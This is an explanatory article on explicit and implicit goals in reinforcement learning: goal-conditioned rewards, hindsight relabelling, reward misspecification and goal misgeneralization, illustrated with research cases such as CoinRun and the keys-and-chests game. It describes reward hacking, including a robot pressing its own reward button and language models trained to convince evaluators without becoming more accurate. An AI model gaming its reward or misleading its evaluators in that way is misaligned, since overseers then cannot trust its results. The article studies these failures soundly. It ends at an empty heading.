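# Explicit and implicit goals in reinforcement learning, and why a policy that is given a goal may not pursue it

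## What is a goal in reinforcement learning, and where can it be written down?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an *agent*, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robots and language models in this way. An agent's "goal" can mean several things, which may differ. A designer can write a goal into the reward function, which is the rule that scores the agent's behaviour during training, or into the agent's input, as a coordinate, an image or a sentence. The word can also mean the goal that the trained agent actually pursues, which nobody writes down and which an observer has to infer from the agent's behaviour.

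Take a robot that delivers parcels in an office. Its *state* at any moment comprises its position, the parcel it carries and the doors that stand open. It chooses an *action*, such as rolling forward or turning left, and the state changes. After each action it receives a *reward*: say 1 for arriving at the right room and 0 for anything else. An *episode* is one delivery from start to finish, after which the robot goes back and begins again. Its *policy* is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The usual notation is π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and to learn is to adjust the network's weights. (A real robot observes less than the full state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, keeps the two apart but notes that researchers often assume, for simplicity,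 that they coincide.)

Learning aims at a high *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, in which later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if the agent takes fifteen steps to reach it, but 0.84 if it takes seventeen. Discounting therefore encourages the robot to take the shorter route, although its designer rewarded only arrival. The reward function alone does not specify everything that training encourages.

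Training covers only some corridors, starting points and rooms, each with a certain frequency. These situations and their frequencies make up the *training distribution*, and anything training did not cover is *out of distribution*. Examples are a refurnished corridor, a room that never ordered anything, and a new combination of familiar things, such as a known room approached from a lift that the robot has only used on the way to other rooms. Designers often widen the range by generating environments at random. Murphy gives the example of video games that build a new level for each episode, which forces the agent to generalise across levels. But a random generator varies only what its programmer chose to vary, so training does not test the agent on changes to any other feature, however many levels it includes.

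### One goal for all episodes, or a new goal for each

In the simplest arrangement, one reward function holds for every episode. The robot always delivers to the mail room and is rewarded for arriving there. Its policy π(a|s) receives a position and a camera image, neither of which identifies the mail room as the destination. In their survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out that an agent in this traditional setting receives rewards for the transitions it experiences but has no access to the reward function itself, so it has to act to find out what is rewarded. The mail room is then an *implicit goal*: no input specifies it, and the agent can acquire it only through rewards or demonstrations and the features that go with them. Even if the camera shows a sign that reads "Mail", nothing marks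 that sign as the one to head for.

The alternative is to set a goal for each episode and tell the agent. Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard formulation. At the start of an episode the environment draws a starting state and, from a separate distribution, a goal g. The policy receives g along with the state at every step, so its form is π(a|s,g). The reward function takes g as well, and pays 1 when the agent's next state is g and 0 otherwise. Arrival ends the episode. Training then looks for the policy with the highest return on average over goals:

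maximise over π: E_g E_π [ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t, g) ], with each action a_t drawn from π(·|s_t, g).

The goal g is an input to both the policy and the reward. The part of the policy's input that states the goal is the *goal signal*, a policy that takes this signal is a *goal-conditioned policy*, and r(s,a,g) is a *goal-conditioned reward*. The goal need not be a state, and Murphy describes a version in which g is a sentence, s is an image, and the reward is the similarity between the two as measured by a vision-language model. In this version, the goal can be partly reached, and the reward depends on how well the model matches images to text.

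The idea is more than thirty years old. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm called DG-learning for goals that change while the agent is learning. A companion paper, Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, mentions a delivery robot that takes new orders as the typical case, and explains the method. The agent estimates DG(s,a,g), the number of steps it should expect to need from situation s to goal g if it begins with action a and acts optimally from then on. The value is 0 when s is already the goal. Otherwise it is one step plus the expected distance that remains:

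DG(s,a,g) = 1 + Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) · min_a′ DG(s′,a′,g),

where T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. To act, the agent picks whichever action has the smallest DG value for the current goal. There is no reward function in this scheme at all, since the named goal does its work. One step of experience can also improve the estimates for every goal, whichever one the agent was seeking at the time, an idea that returns in hindsight relabelling (training on a past trajectory as if the state it reached had been its goal). With such updates, Kaelbling reports, the algorithm learned changing goals from about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning, the standard method of the day, required. The price was a table with an entry for every combination of situation, action and goal: four million entries for a building with a thousand locations and four directions of movement.

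*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced such tables with a learned function V(s,g;θ), which estimates how much reward an agent in state s can expect if its goal is g. The function uses the same parameters θ for all states and goals, so it can produce estimates for goals it wasn't trained on. The paper does not address where goals come from. Its goals are mostly states, and the agent receives a reward for entering the chosen one.

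The terms "explicit" and "implicit" have a related sense in work on planning. *Methods for deciding what to do next and learning* associates explicit goals with classical planning, in which the agent works out a course of action by reasoning, and implicit goals with reactive planning, in which the agent responds to its surroundings with little or no reasoning.

Durugkar and colleagues remark that an agent given its goal at the start of the episode knows the reward function, unlike agents in RL generally. This is true if the agent also has the rule for turning a goal into a reward, but a freshly initialised neural network does not. In the most direct design that Schaul and colleagues consider, the network's input is a single list of numbers, with the state followed by the goal. The network learns to treat the last few numbers as a destination only through training.

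### The goal given, the goal rewarded and the goal pursued

Suppose the robot now receives a room number with each parcel, such as room 12. The *goal given* is the room specified by that number. The *goal rewarded* is the outcome that earns reward in training. The designer hopes this is a parcel in room 12, but it depends on the device that does the scoring. The *goal pursued* is the outcome that the trained policy competently brings about, including in conditions absent from training. If the robot works as its designer hoped, all three goals are the same room, and the distinction has no practical use.

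Suppose the scoring device is a button beside each door, which the recipient should press on receiving a parcel. The robot discovers that it can bump the button itself and roll away with the parcel still on board. The signal specified a delivery to room 12, but the robot received its reward for a press of the button outside room 12. The reward does not match the signal, so it is *misspecified*. This failure can appear without any change in the situation. The robot behaves in the office exactly as it did in training, where it got the highest score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a similar experiment with language models, in which feedback on answers made the systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate.

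When a goal is implicit, there is no goal signal to compare with the reward, so the reward has to be compared with what the designer intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines goal misspecification, also called "outer alignment" failure, this way, as a training objective that does not accurately capture human intentions or values. An explicit signal can also differ from what was intended. If the sender types 12 but means 21, the signal and reward agree perfectly, but the parcel still goes to the wrong place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as misspecification too, since its definition covers any goal from a developer or a user that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one.

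Now suppose the button is repaired, so that the robot earns its reward only when the parcel is in the right room. Suppose also that throughout training, the people waiting for a parcel left their doors open and everyone else kept theirs shut. "Go to the room with this number" and "go to the open door" then earn the same reward in every episode, so further training on such episodes will not favour one over the other. The open door is a *cue*, a feature that accompanies the goal in training but is not part of it. One day the robot is given a parcel for room 12, whose door is shut, and delivers it to room 15, whose door is open. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the reward is correct but the behaviour no longer matches it in new conditions.

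*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, including a video-game agent that ran to the end of the level when its coin was somewhere else. The paper calls the reward function used in training, R, the "intended objective", and the one that the agent appears to optimise after the change, R′, its "behavioural objective". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms true goal and proxy goal, and calls a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Such a level never provides a training signal against the proxy. In the robot example, every episode in which the only open door is at the correct room is non-distinguishing.

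Both gaps can occur in the same system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out: a robot could seek out open doors and bump the buttons beside them. But the gaps need different fixes. A better reward function closes the gap between what the signal states and what training rewards, but it does not help the robot that follows open doors, because that robot's reward was already right. Its training lacked episodes in which the open door did not match the number.

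Authors use the word "goal" in different ways. For Kaelbling, a goal is a situation that somebody specifies to the learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "goal" as a synonym for a reward function. Langosco and colleagues use it for goal-directed behaviour, not just goal states. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact representation that the policy can take as input, paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. This definition ties the representation to the reward. It suits agents that invent their own goals, which are the subject of their survey, but it makes it hard to describe an agent that was given one goal and rewarded for another.

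### What it means for a policy to pursue something

A policy pursues an outcome if it competently brings that outcome about across varied conditions. A robot that reaches room 12 from the lift, from the stairs and around a stack of chairs pursues room 12. A robot that gets there only from the lift, by replaying memorised wheel movements, does not, even though the two look the same under ordinary conditions. Pursuit in this sense implies nothing about desires or about anything inside the network. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well there, and does not require the system to represent the goal internally. Several goals may fit the same behaviour. The robot's behaviour in training fits both the goal of reaching room 12 and the goal of reaching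 an open door, so any statement about what it pursues is a hypothesis that its behaviour in new conditions may refute.

Many failures out of distribution involve no wrong goal. In a *capability failure*, the agent behaves incompetently: it gets stuck, wanders about or breaks down. Shah and colleagues produced both a capability failure and a wrong-goal failure in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, in a simulated arena with obstacles. During training, an expert bot in the same arena took the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters flipped the agent's observations vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it as skilfully as before and accumulated penalties,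 even though it could observe its past reward. The agent could still navigate, but it used that skill to follow its partner, which no longer led it to the spheres in the correct order.

The line between goal misgeneralization and a failure of capability depends somewhat on the definition. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's trajectory τ. One treats the agent as an optimiser of some reward function and averages the probability of τ over many candidate functions, which gives p_agt(τ). The other treats it as a device that executes a fixed policy and averages over policies, which gives p_dev(τ). A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. Shah and colleagues add that the system must also be capable of the *intended* task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that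 a little tuning would get it to perform well. Consider a robot that cannot read door numbers in dim light and heads for an open door instead. Under the first definition, its goal has misgeneralized if its path looks purposeful enough. Under the second, it must also be able to learn to read in dim light with a little tuning. The added condition seems more useful for deciding what to fix, since a robot that cannot see well enough needs a better camera before any change to its goal.

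The formula is also hard to apply outside small worlds. One natural way to compute p_agt would be to train an agent on each candidate reward function and record what it does. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable in practice, and they checked their definition in a gridworld. The formula has no set cutoff for a "low" reward either. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer one possible threshold for harm, the value that results if nobody deploys an agent. Measured against that threshold, the two failures in the sphere arena differ sharply. Standing still or moving at random there would usually bring a reward of 0 or 1, according to Shah and colleagues, while following the anti-expert brought a significantly negative reward.

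A wrong goal does more harm in a more competent agent, so a sensible repair can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world responds to its actions and a learned model of which outcomes are rewarding. Making the world model more accurate should reduce capability failures. But if the model of reward is systematically biased, a more accurate world model can also worsen goal misgeneralization, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong outcome. For example, a delivery robot heading for the wrong open door would reach it sooner with a better map.

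## How does a policy receive an explicit goal and learn what it means?

What the delivery robot learns to do with a room number depends on its training data and on how its designers score each episode.

The standard description is a *goal-augmented Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of an RL environment, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The augmented version adds goals, and *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) writes it as (S, A, G, P, r, γ). S is the set of states, A the set of actions and G the set of goals that the agent may receive. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, r(s,a,g) is the goal-conditioned reward, and γ is the discount factor. The goal appears in r but not in P, because corridors and doors work the same way whichever room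 the parcel is for.

*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) turns this back into an ordinary process by treating the pair (s,g) as one larger state, whose second half never changes during an episode:

P̃((s′,g′) | (s,g), a) = P(s′|s,a) · 1{g′ = g},

where 1{·} equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. Any ordinary RL algorithm can therefore train a goal-conditioned policy. The same rewriting makes it plain that the algorithm has no special treatment for goals. The goal is a few more numbers in the observation, and they differ from the rest only in that they stay constant during the episode and affect the reward.

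Training maximises the return averaged over goals, so a policy can do well overall and still fail at particular goals. Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, tracked success at each goal for agents that chose their own goals in three small environments. In two of them, success at individual goals fluctuated widely during training while the average was much steadier. One of those two had no randomness in its transitions, so the researchers suspect that the agent was forgetting goals it had already learned, or that training was unstable in some other way.

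### When does a state count as reaching the goal?

A reward function has to compare a state with a goal, and the two are often different kinds of object. The state of a robot arm includes the angle and speed of every joint, while the goal may be just a pair of coordinates. Designers bridge the gap with a function φ, which maps each state to the goal that it achieves. The usual sparse reward is then

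r(s,a,g) = 1 if d(φ(s), g) ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise,

where s is the state that the agent has reached, d is a distance and δ is a tolerance. "Sparse" means that the agent earns nothing at almost every step.

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to move a box or a puck to a target. The state included all the arm's joints and each object's position, rotation and velocity. The goal was the object's target position, given as three numbers, so φ(s) was the object's current position. The reward is the same whether the arm eases the box into place or shoves it there, because φ discards everything about the arm. In evaluation, they counted a push as successful if the box ended within 7 cm of its target, but allowed 20 cm for a puck that had to slide to a target beyond the arm's reach.

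A φ that keeps too much causes the opposite problem. One of Åström and colleagues' environments was a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The real task is to pass a certain position at any speed. Their method was meant to work in any environment, so it used the whole observation, including velocity, as the goal. A car with the goal (−1.6, 0.0) has to be nearly stationary at position −1.6, and gets no credit for arriving there fast. Åström and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores many ways of completing the task, and they are working on goals that cover a range of values.

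Even with φ and δ fixed, different rewards can encourage different behaviour. Durugkar and colleagues end the episode on arrival, so the agent only has to reach the target. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards the agent for every step it spends at the goal, so the same input (3,4) means "go to (3,4) and stay there". Another common convention is a reward of −1 at every step until arrival and 0 afterwards, which makes the value of a state roughly minus the number of steps remaining. *ViSA* (2026) uses no tolerance. Its reward is (1 − γ) times the probability that the next state is g, so the value measures how likely the agent is to be at g in the future, with later times counting for less.

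Sparse rewards make learning slow, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an alternative, which is to reward the agent at each step for being closer to the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several rewards of this kind on their arm, and it failed to learn any of the tasks. They suggest two reasons. The distance reward was quite different from the success condition, which depended only on where the object ended up. It also penalised every push in the wrong direction, which made it safer to leave the box alone, and some agents learned not to touch it at all even though their goal was still a position for the box.

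### Coordinates, images, labels, sentences and returns

Coordinates are only one form of goal signal. The table sets out the main ones.

| Goal signal | What it can express | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Target values for chosen features of the state | A distance and a tolerance |
| Goal image | How the whole scene should look | Usually a distance between learned encodings of two images |
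| Task label | One of N tasks fixed in advance | A separate reward function for each label |
| Sentence | Categories, alternatives, relations, the order of events | A hand-written rule, a trained classifier, a vision-language model or a person |
| Target return | How much reward the episode should bring | The reward function that the environment already has |

A task label is usually a *one-hot* vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the chosen task. The label for room 12 is no closer to the label for room 13 than to the label for room 40, even if rooms 12 and 13 are similar. If the goal is given as coordinates instead, nearby goals have similar inputs, which gives a network a basis for generalising between them.

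A goal image of a parcel on a desk in room 12 also shows the position of the chair and the light from the window, which aren't meant to be part of the goal. According to Colas and colleagues, a generative model trained on images the agent has already seen usually determines which differences between images count. The encoding this model learns serves as φ, and if it barely captures a small parcel, an image of the empty desk may count as success.

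Sentences can express goals that no single target state captures. Colas and colleagues mention the instruction to open a yellow door after a purple one, which depends on the history of the episode as well as its final state. It is harder to check whether such goals have been met. Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *VADAR*, used a vision-language model to judge whether a simulated robot had completed each stage of a kitchen task. The robot eventually succeeded about as often as one trained with perfect labels, and needed only modestly more experience. The test covered one task, whose stages were defined in advance.

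A target return differs from a goal that sets a particular outcome, because it specifies a score and leaves open how to get it. An agent given a target of 50 points must have learned from past episodes what behaviour goes with that score, and asking for a higher return does not guarantee one. Colas and colleagues describe a related signal, a set of weights on several objectives such as speed and energy use, which also sets no particular outcome.

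### Where the signal enters

Schaul and colleagues compared the design that joins state and goal in a single list with a *two-stream* network, which encodes the state and the goal separately, then combines the two encodings into a value with a simple operation such as a dot product. The two-stream design allows a shortcut in training when the values for many pairs of state and goal are already known. These values form a table with states as rows and goals as columns. A standard factorisation of the table gives a short vector for each row and column, and the two parts of the network learn to produce those vectors. In a small gridworld, this was about ten times faster than training the whole network directly.

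The two streams can also share their first layers, so that a place has similar features whether it is the current state or the goal. Schaul and colleagues trained such a network in a maze of four rooms, with goals in only three of them. The learned values could still guide the agent to goals in the fourth room. The network had already been trained on places in that room as states, and what it had learned about them carried over when they became goals. If the goal were given as an arbitrary room number, it would not share features with the states in this way.

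Designers can also process the goal before giving it to the network. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, the arm's policy received the target's position relative to the object, not its position on the table, so it did not have to learn to subtract the object's position from the target's.

Many RL algorithms train two networks, a policy and a *critic*. The critic estimates Q(s,a,g), the return to expect after taking action a in state s when the goal is g, and the policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Designers can supply the goal to the critic, to the policy or to both, and an encoding of the goal that works well for the critic may be useless to the policy. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which an agent on a line of integers can step left or right. The value of its position depends only on its distance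 from the goal, so an encoding that keeps just |s − g| is enough to predict values exactly. But this encoding turns a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right into the same number, 1, so it doesn't give the policy the direction of the goal.

They measure what such an encoding Z loses by the conditional mutual information I(A;G|S,Z), which is how much the full goal G still reveals about the right action A once the state S and the encoding are known. If this quantity is above zero, a policy that sees only S and Z cannot match the optimal one, however much data or training it gets. The problem also appears in simulated tasks with cubes, where Hyeon and colleagues gave two policies a perfect sequence of intermediate goals. The policy whose goal encoding came from value learning succeeded far less often than the one whose encoding had been trained along with the policy, even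 though the value function reliably ranked states along the route.

### A critic with the goal and a policy without it

Saxena and colleagues went further and removed the goal from the policy altogether. Their simulated robots carried out long manipulation tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, each divided into a fixed set of subgoals. In the conventional arrangement, both the critic and the policy receive the first unfinished subgoal. An "implicit" variant gives it only to the critic. The authors' own method, VaDar (for "value disaggregation"), also keeps subgoals out of the policy, but it trains the critic on every subgoal at every step. The policy then maximises a weighted sum of the critic's estimates:

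Q_agg(s,a) = Σ_g w[g] · Q(s,a,g).

By default, the weights cover the subgoals after the current one. This gives the robot an incentive to grasp a plate in a way that suits the rack, whereas a policy trained only for the current subgoal would use any grasp that lifts the plate.

On the dishwasher task, only VaDar succeeded reliably. On a pan-soaking task, it succeeded nearly twice as often as the implicit variant, the next best method. On two shorter tasks, all three arrangements performed about equally when they used the same strong base algorithm.

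The gains do not seem to come from removing the goal from the policy. In the pan task, performance came close to VaDar's when the policy was given the current subgoal again and the sum over future subgoals was kept. When the sum was reduced to the current subgoal, VaDar did no better than the conventional arrangement. A separate test suggests that the critic produced the gains. In that test, a frozen policy that had learned from demonstrations proposed four candidate movements at a time, and the critic chose among them. On a task of hanging up a tool, the frozen policy alone succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 77% with VaDar's critic and 44% with a critic trained only on the final outcome. On a tea-arranging task, success rose from 23% to 55% with VaDar's critic and stayed at 23% with the outcome-only critic.

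The policy could do without a goal signal because the task never changed. The state shows whether the plate is still on the counter or already in the rack, which is enough to determine the next move. By contrast, a delivery robot outside the lift may have to turn left for room 12 and right for room 15, and its policy cannot tell which way to go without receiving the room number, however good its critic is. Saxena and colleagues leave image and text goals to future work. In their experiments, explicit subgoals helped to train the policy, and the overall task is an implicit goal of the finished policy.

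### Hindsight relabelling

A robot arm that moves at random will almost never land within tolerance of its target. Under a sparse reward, nearly every early episode therefore gets no reward, and the data don't show which actions are better. Hindsight relabelling turns these failures into useful examples. Suppose φ gives the position of the arm's hand above a table, and the arm receives the goal (3,4).

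1. The policy takes the goal (3,4) as input at every step. The arm moves, misses, and ends at (1,2), about 2.8 units from the target.
2. The algorithm stores each step in a memory called the *replay buffer*, with the state, the action, the next state, the goal (3,4) and a reward of 0.
3. It applies φ to the final state, which gives (1,2), and stores every step a second time with (1,2) as the goal. The states and actions are unchanged, but the algorithm recomputes the reward, and the last step now earns 1.
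4. It draws random batches from the buffer, with both kinds of record in them, and updates the value function and the policy.

The relabelled record is as accurate as the original. The goal influenced which actions the policy chose, but not where they led, since P does not depend on g. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen, because a policy aiming for (1,2) might well have moved differently. As episodes accumulate, the arm ends up in many places, and each supplies examples of how to reach a goal. The network can then generalise from these to (3,4), even if the arm has never been there.

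Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight relabelling with a toy problem. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting string into a random target string. The reward is −1 at every step until the two match. There are 8,192 possible strings with 13 bits and about 10^15 with 50, so random search soon becomes hopeless. Deep Q-Network, a standard algorithm of the time that estimates a value for each action and usually picks the action with the highest, solved the problem only up to n = 13. With hindsight relabelling, the same algorithm solved it easily up to n = 50. The problem favours relabelling because every episode ends in a string that can serve as a new goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues also acknowledge that a reward based on the number of wrong bits would have solved it.

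In the harder test with the arm, the base algorithm learned none of the three tasks (pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing) without relabelling, but learned all of them almost perfectly with it. The best rule for choosing substitute goals drew them from states that the arm reached later in the same episode, with four or eight relabelled copies for each original. More copies than that lowered performance because records with the original goals became too rare in the buffer. Relabelling also helped when every episode had the same goal, although learning was faster with varied goals. The paper therefore recommends training on many goals even if only one matters.

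They then transferred the pick-and-place policy to a physical arm, where it succeeded in two trials out of five. The policy had trained on exact positions, and it failed when the camera's estimate of the box's position was slightly off. After retraining with noise added to the observations, it succeeded in all five. This was a failure of capability, and fixing it did not involve changing the goal.

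Relabelling has limits. The algorithm needs a φ that it can apply to any state. This is easy when goals are positions but much harder when they are sentences, because something has to describe in words what the robot achieved by accident. Saxena and colleagues found that relabelling performed much worse than VaDar on simulated kitchen tasks that involved a lot of physical contact, even with the same information about subgoals.

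### Imitation without a reward

Once the records have new goals, an algorithm can do without the reward. *Goal-conditioned supervised learning*, a form of goal-conditioned imitation, treats the trajectory that ended at (1,2) as an expert demonstration of how to get to (1,2), and trains the policy to copy it. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, write the objective as

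maximise over π: E [ log π(a_t | s_t, g′) ],

where a_t is the action recorded in state s_t, and g′ is usually a state that the agent reached later in the same trajectory. It can also be a goal that a human demonstrator supplied. The network learns to answer the question "which action did the agent take here, on occasions when it later arrived at g′?" This is ordinary supervised learning, and it tends to be more stable than RL.

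However, the policy also copies detours. If the arm reached (1,2) by way of the far edge of the table, the objective raises the probability of that route and has no term that favours a shorter one. RL with relabelled goals does favour shorter routes, because discounting (or a reward of −1 per step) gives them a higher value. Zhang and colleagues add that imitation can reinforce an agent's early habits, because whatever the agent does becomes a correct demonstration of how to reach some goal.

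They also object that the method throws away the original goal. The arm's failure to reach (3,4) is evidence that its actions were poor choices for that goal, but the training objective doesn't use this evidence. Their alternative uses both goals. One part of the loss trains the network to copy the actions under the relabelled goal, as before. The other trains it to predict success at the original goal, with a low target if the trajectory ended far from that goal. Instead of defining distance by hand, they train a second function to estimate whether two states lie close together in the agent's experience. In their experiments, the method matched or beat leading methods based on imitation and on hindsight relabelling.

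### Where the numbers get their meaning

Suppose a designer swaps two one-hot task labels throughout training, so that the robot earns a reward at room 15 when given the label for room 12, and at room 12 when given the label for room 15. The robot learns just as easily, and afterwards it takes parcels labelled 12 to room 15. This happens because a one-hot vector gets all its meaning from the reward that went with it in training.

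In goal-conditioned imitation, the relabelling rule determines what a goal means. If every goal in the data is a state the agent reached later, then (1,2) comes to mean "be at (1,2) at some later point", with no preference for getting there sooner. If φ returns the position of the wrist when the designer meant the fingertips, each relabelled record teaches the policy to bring the wrist to the target. When people supply the demonstrations, the meaning of a sentence depends on the movements they paired with it.

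If the goal is a sentence or an image rather than a label, a pretrained network already encodes some of what it means. A language model trained on a lot of text encodes "cup" and "mug" as similar, so a robot policy built on it may respond sensibly to "mug" after training only on "cup". The policy would also have some difficulty learning from instructions in which "left" and "right" were swapped, because the pretrained encoding relates those words to others that were not swapped. But the policy still has to learn from its own training which motor commands move its arm to the left, because text alone does not determine this.

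Colas and colleagues observe that a goal gets its meaning from both the reward function, which defines what counts as achieving it, and the policy, which embodies a way of achieving it. During training, the reward function can correct the policy when its behavior doesn't meet that definition. After training, the reward function usually no longer runs, so a robot sent to room 12 relies only on how its policy learned to respond to the number.

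## What does an agent learn to pursue when the goal is left implicit?

When no input states the goal, only the reward connects the agent's behaviour to it, and the reward comes with everything else in the scene. Suppose the delivery robot always goes to the mail room, which has a sign on its door and a large window beside it. Its policy gives each action a score and chooses high-scoring actions more often. Let the score for turning left be

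h(left) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ is 1 if the sign is to the left and 0 otherwise, x₂ does the same for the window, and training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂. After the robot turns left, a policy-gradient algorithm (the family that trained nearly all the agents below) changes each weight in proportion to

A · (1 − π(left|s)) · x_i,

where A measures how much better the return was than expected. The sign and the window are always side by side, so x₁ and x₂ are equal at every step and the two weights get identical updates. The robot ends up steering by the window as much as by the sign. If the window is visible from further down the corridor, x₂ is 1 at more steps and the window ends up with the larger weight. The reward was correct throughout.

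A neural network builds its own features, so its architecture and training algorithm affect which ones it relies on most. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy uses simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. They give two preconditions for goal misgeneralization, both of which almost any realistic task meets. The training environment must vary enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise the agent just memorises movements, and some proxy must be correlated with the reward in training but not later.

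### The coin, the corner and the keys

Their experiments used modified games from Procgen, a suite of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. The agents typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

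"Move right" and "go to the end wall" both fit this behaviour. To distinguish them, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which supports "move right". The critic, however, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on its estimates. The policy and the critic had trained on the same rewards and shared most of their image-processing layers, yet they learned different proxies, so inferring the policy's goal from the critic would have been a mistake.

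The coin did have some effect on the policy. The trained agents missed it slightly less often than an agent that cannot see the coin and only runs into it by accident. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents ran past it much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. On those levels, running to the end no longer reliably earned the reward, so training could favour going to the coin over running to the end.

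A small share of such levels may not always be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary reward maximisation is susceptible to goal misgeneralization if the levels are sufficiently rare, and they use this to argue for minimax-regret training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed in larger and larger regions around the corner. Performance improved, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that the cheese was still near the corner in every training maze, so heading there remained a good way to start.

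In the third game, the agent collected keys and was rewarded for each chest it opened with one. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key led to a reward. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display. Unlike the corner of the maze, keys were a means to the reward, but the agent kept collecting them when it already had more than it could use.

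### Which failures count as goal misgeneralization?

Langosco and colleagues' definition depends on whether a low-scoring path looks more like the work of an optimiser than of a fixed device. They checked it on a 20 × 20 grid with four kinds of path. Their formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that an optimiser had produced the path, both when the path led to the goal and when it led efficiently to the goal's former location. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The formula separated these cases clearly, but the researchers had constructed the paths to fit the categories, and the candidate goals were just the squares of the grid.

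Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task, so the CoinRun agent would have to be able to learn quickly to collect moved coins. The 2% result doesn't show this, because those agents had moved coins in their training data from the beginning. Langosco and colleagues define the failure for an RL policy and its reward, whereas Shah and colleagues cover any learned function. Shah and colleagues start from the observation that two settings of a network's parameters can score equally well in training and behave differently afterwards. One of their examples is a language model, Gopher, which had only a prompt with ten worked examples to learn from. Each example involved two unknown numbers that the model had to ask for. Given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question before answering, such as what the value of 6 was.

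In another of their examples, an agent learns to pursue a proxy even though the training data contain evidence against it. The agent moves around a small grid world, where it earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn nothing. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. The short episodes had rewarded apples and not shields, but an agent that always preferred shields could still do well in them. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

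The definition also covers agents that never stop learning. In a second grid world, an agent that learned continuously was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always helped, and its behaviour fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". As it improved, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. The agent's growing skill had created the new situation. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* argues that whenever a system acts, its past experience can count as training and the present as the test. Further learning can correct the mistake only if the mistake leaves the system able to learn. For example, when Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees did not come back.

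### Colour, shape and the three channels of an image

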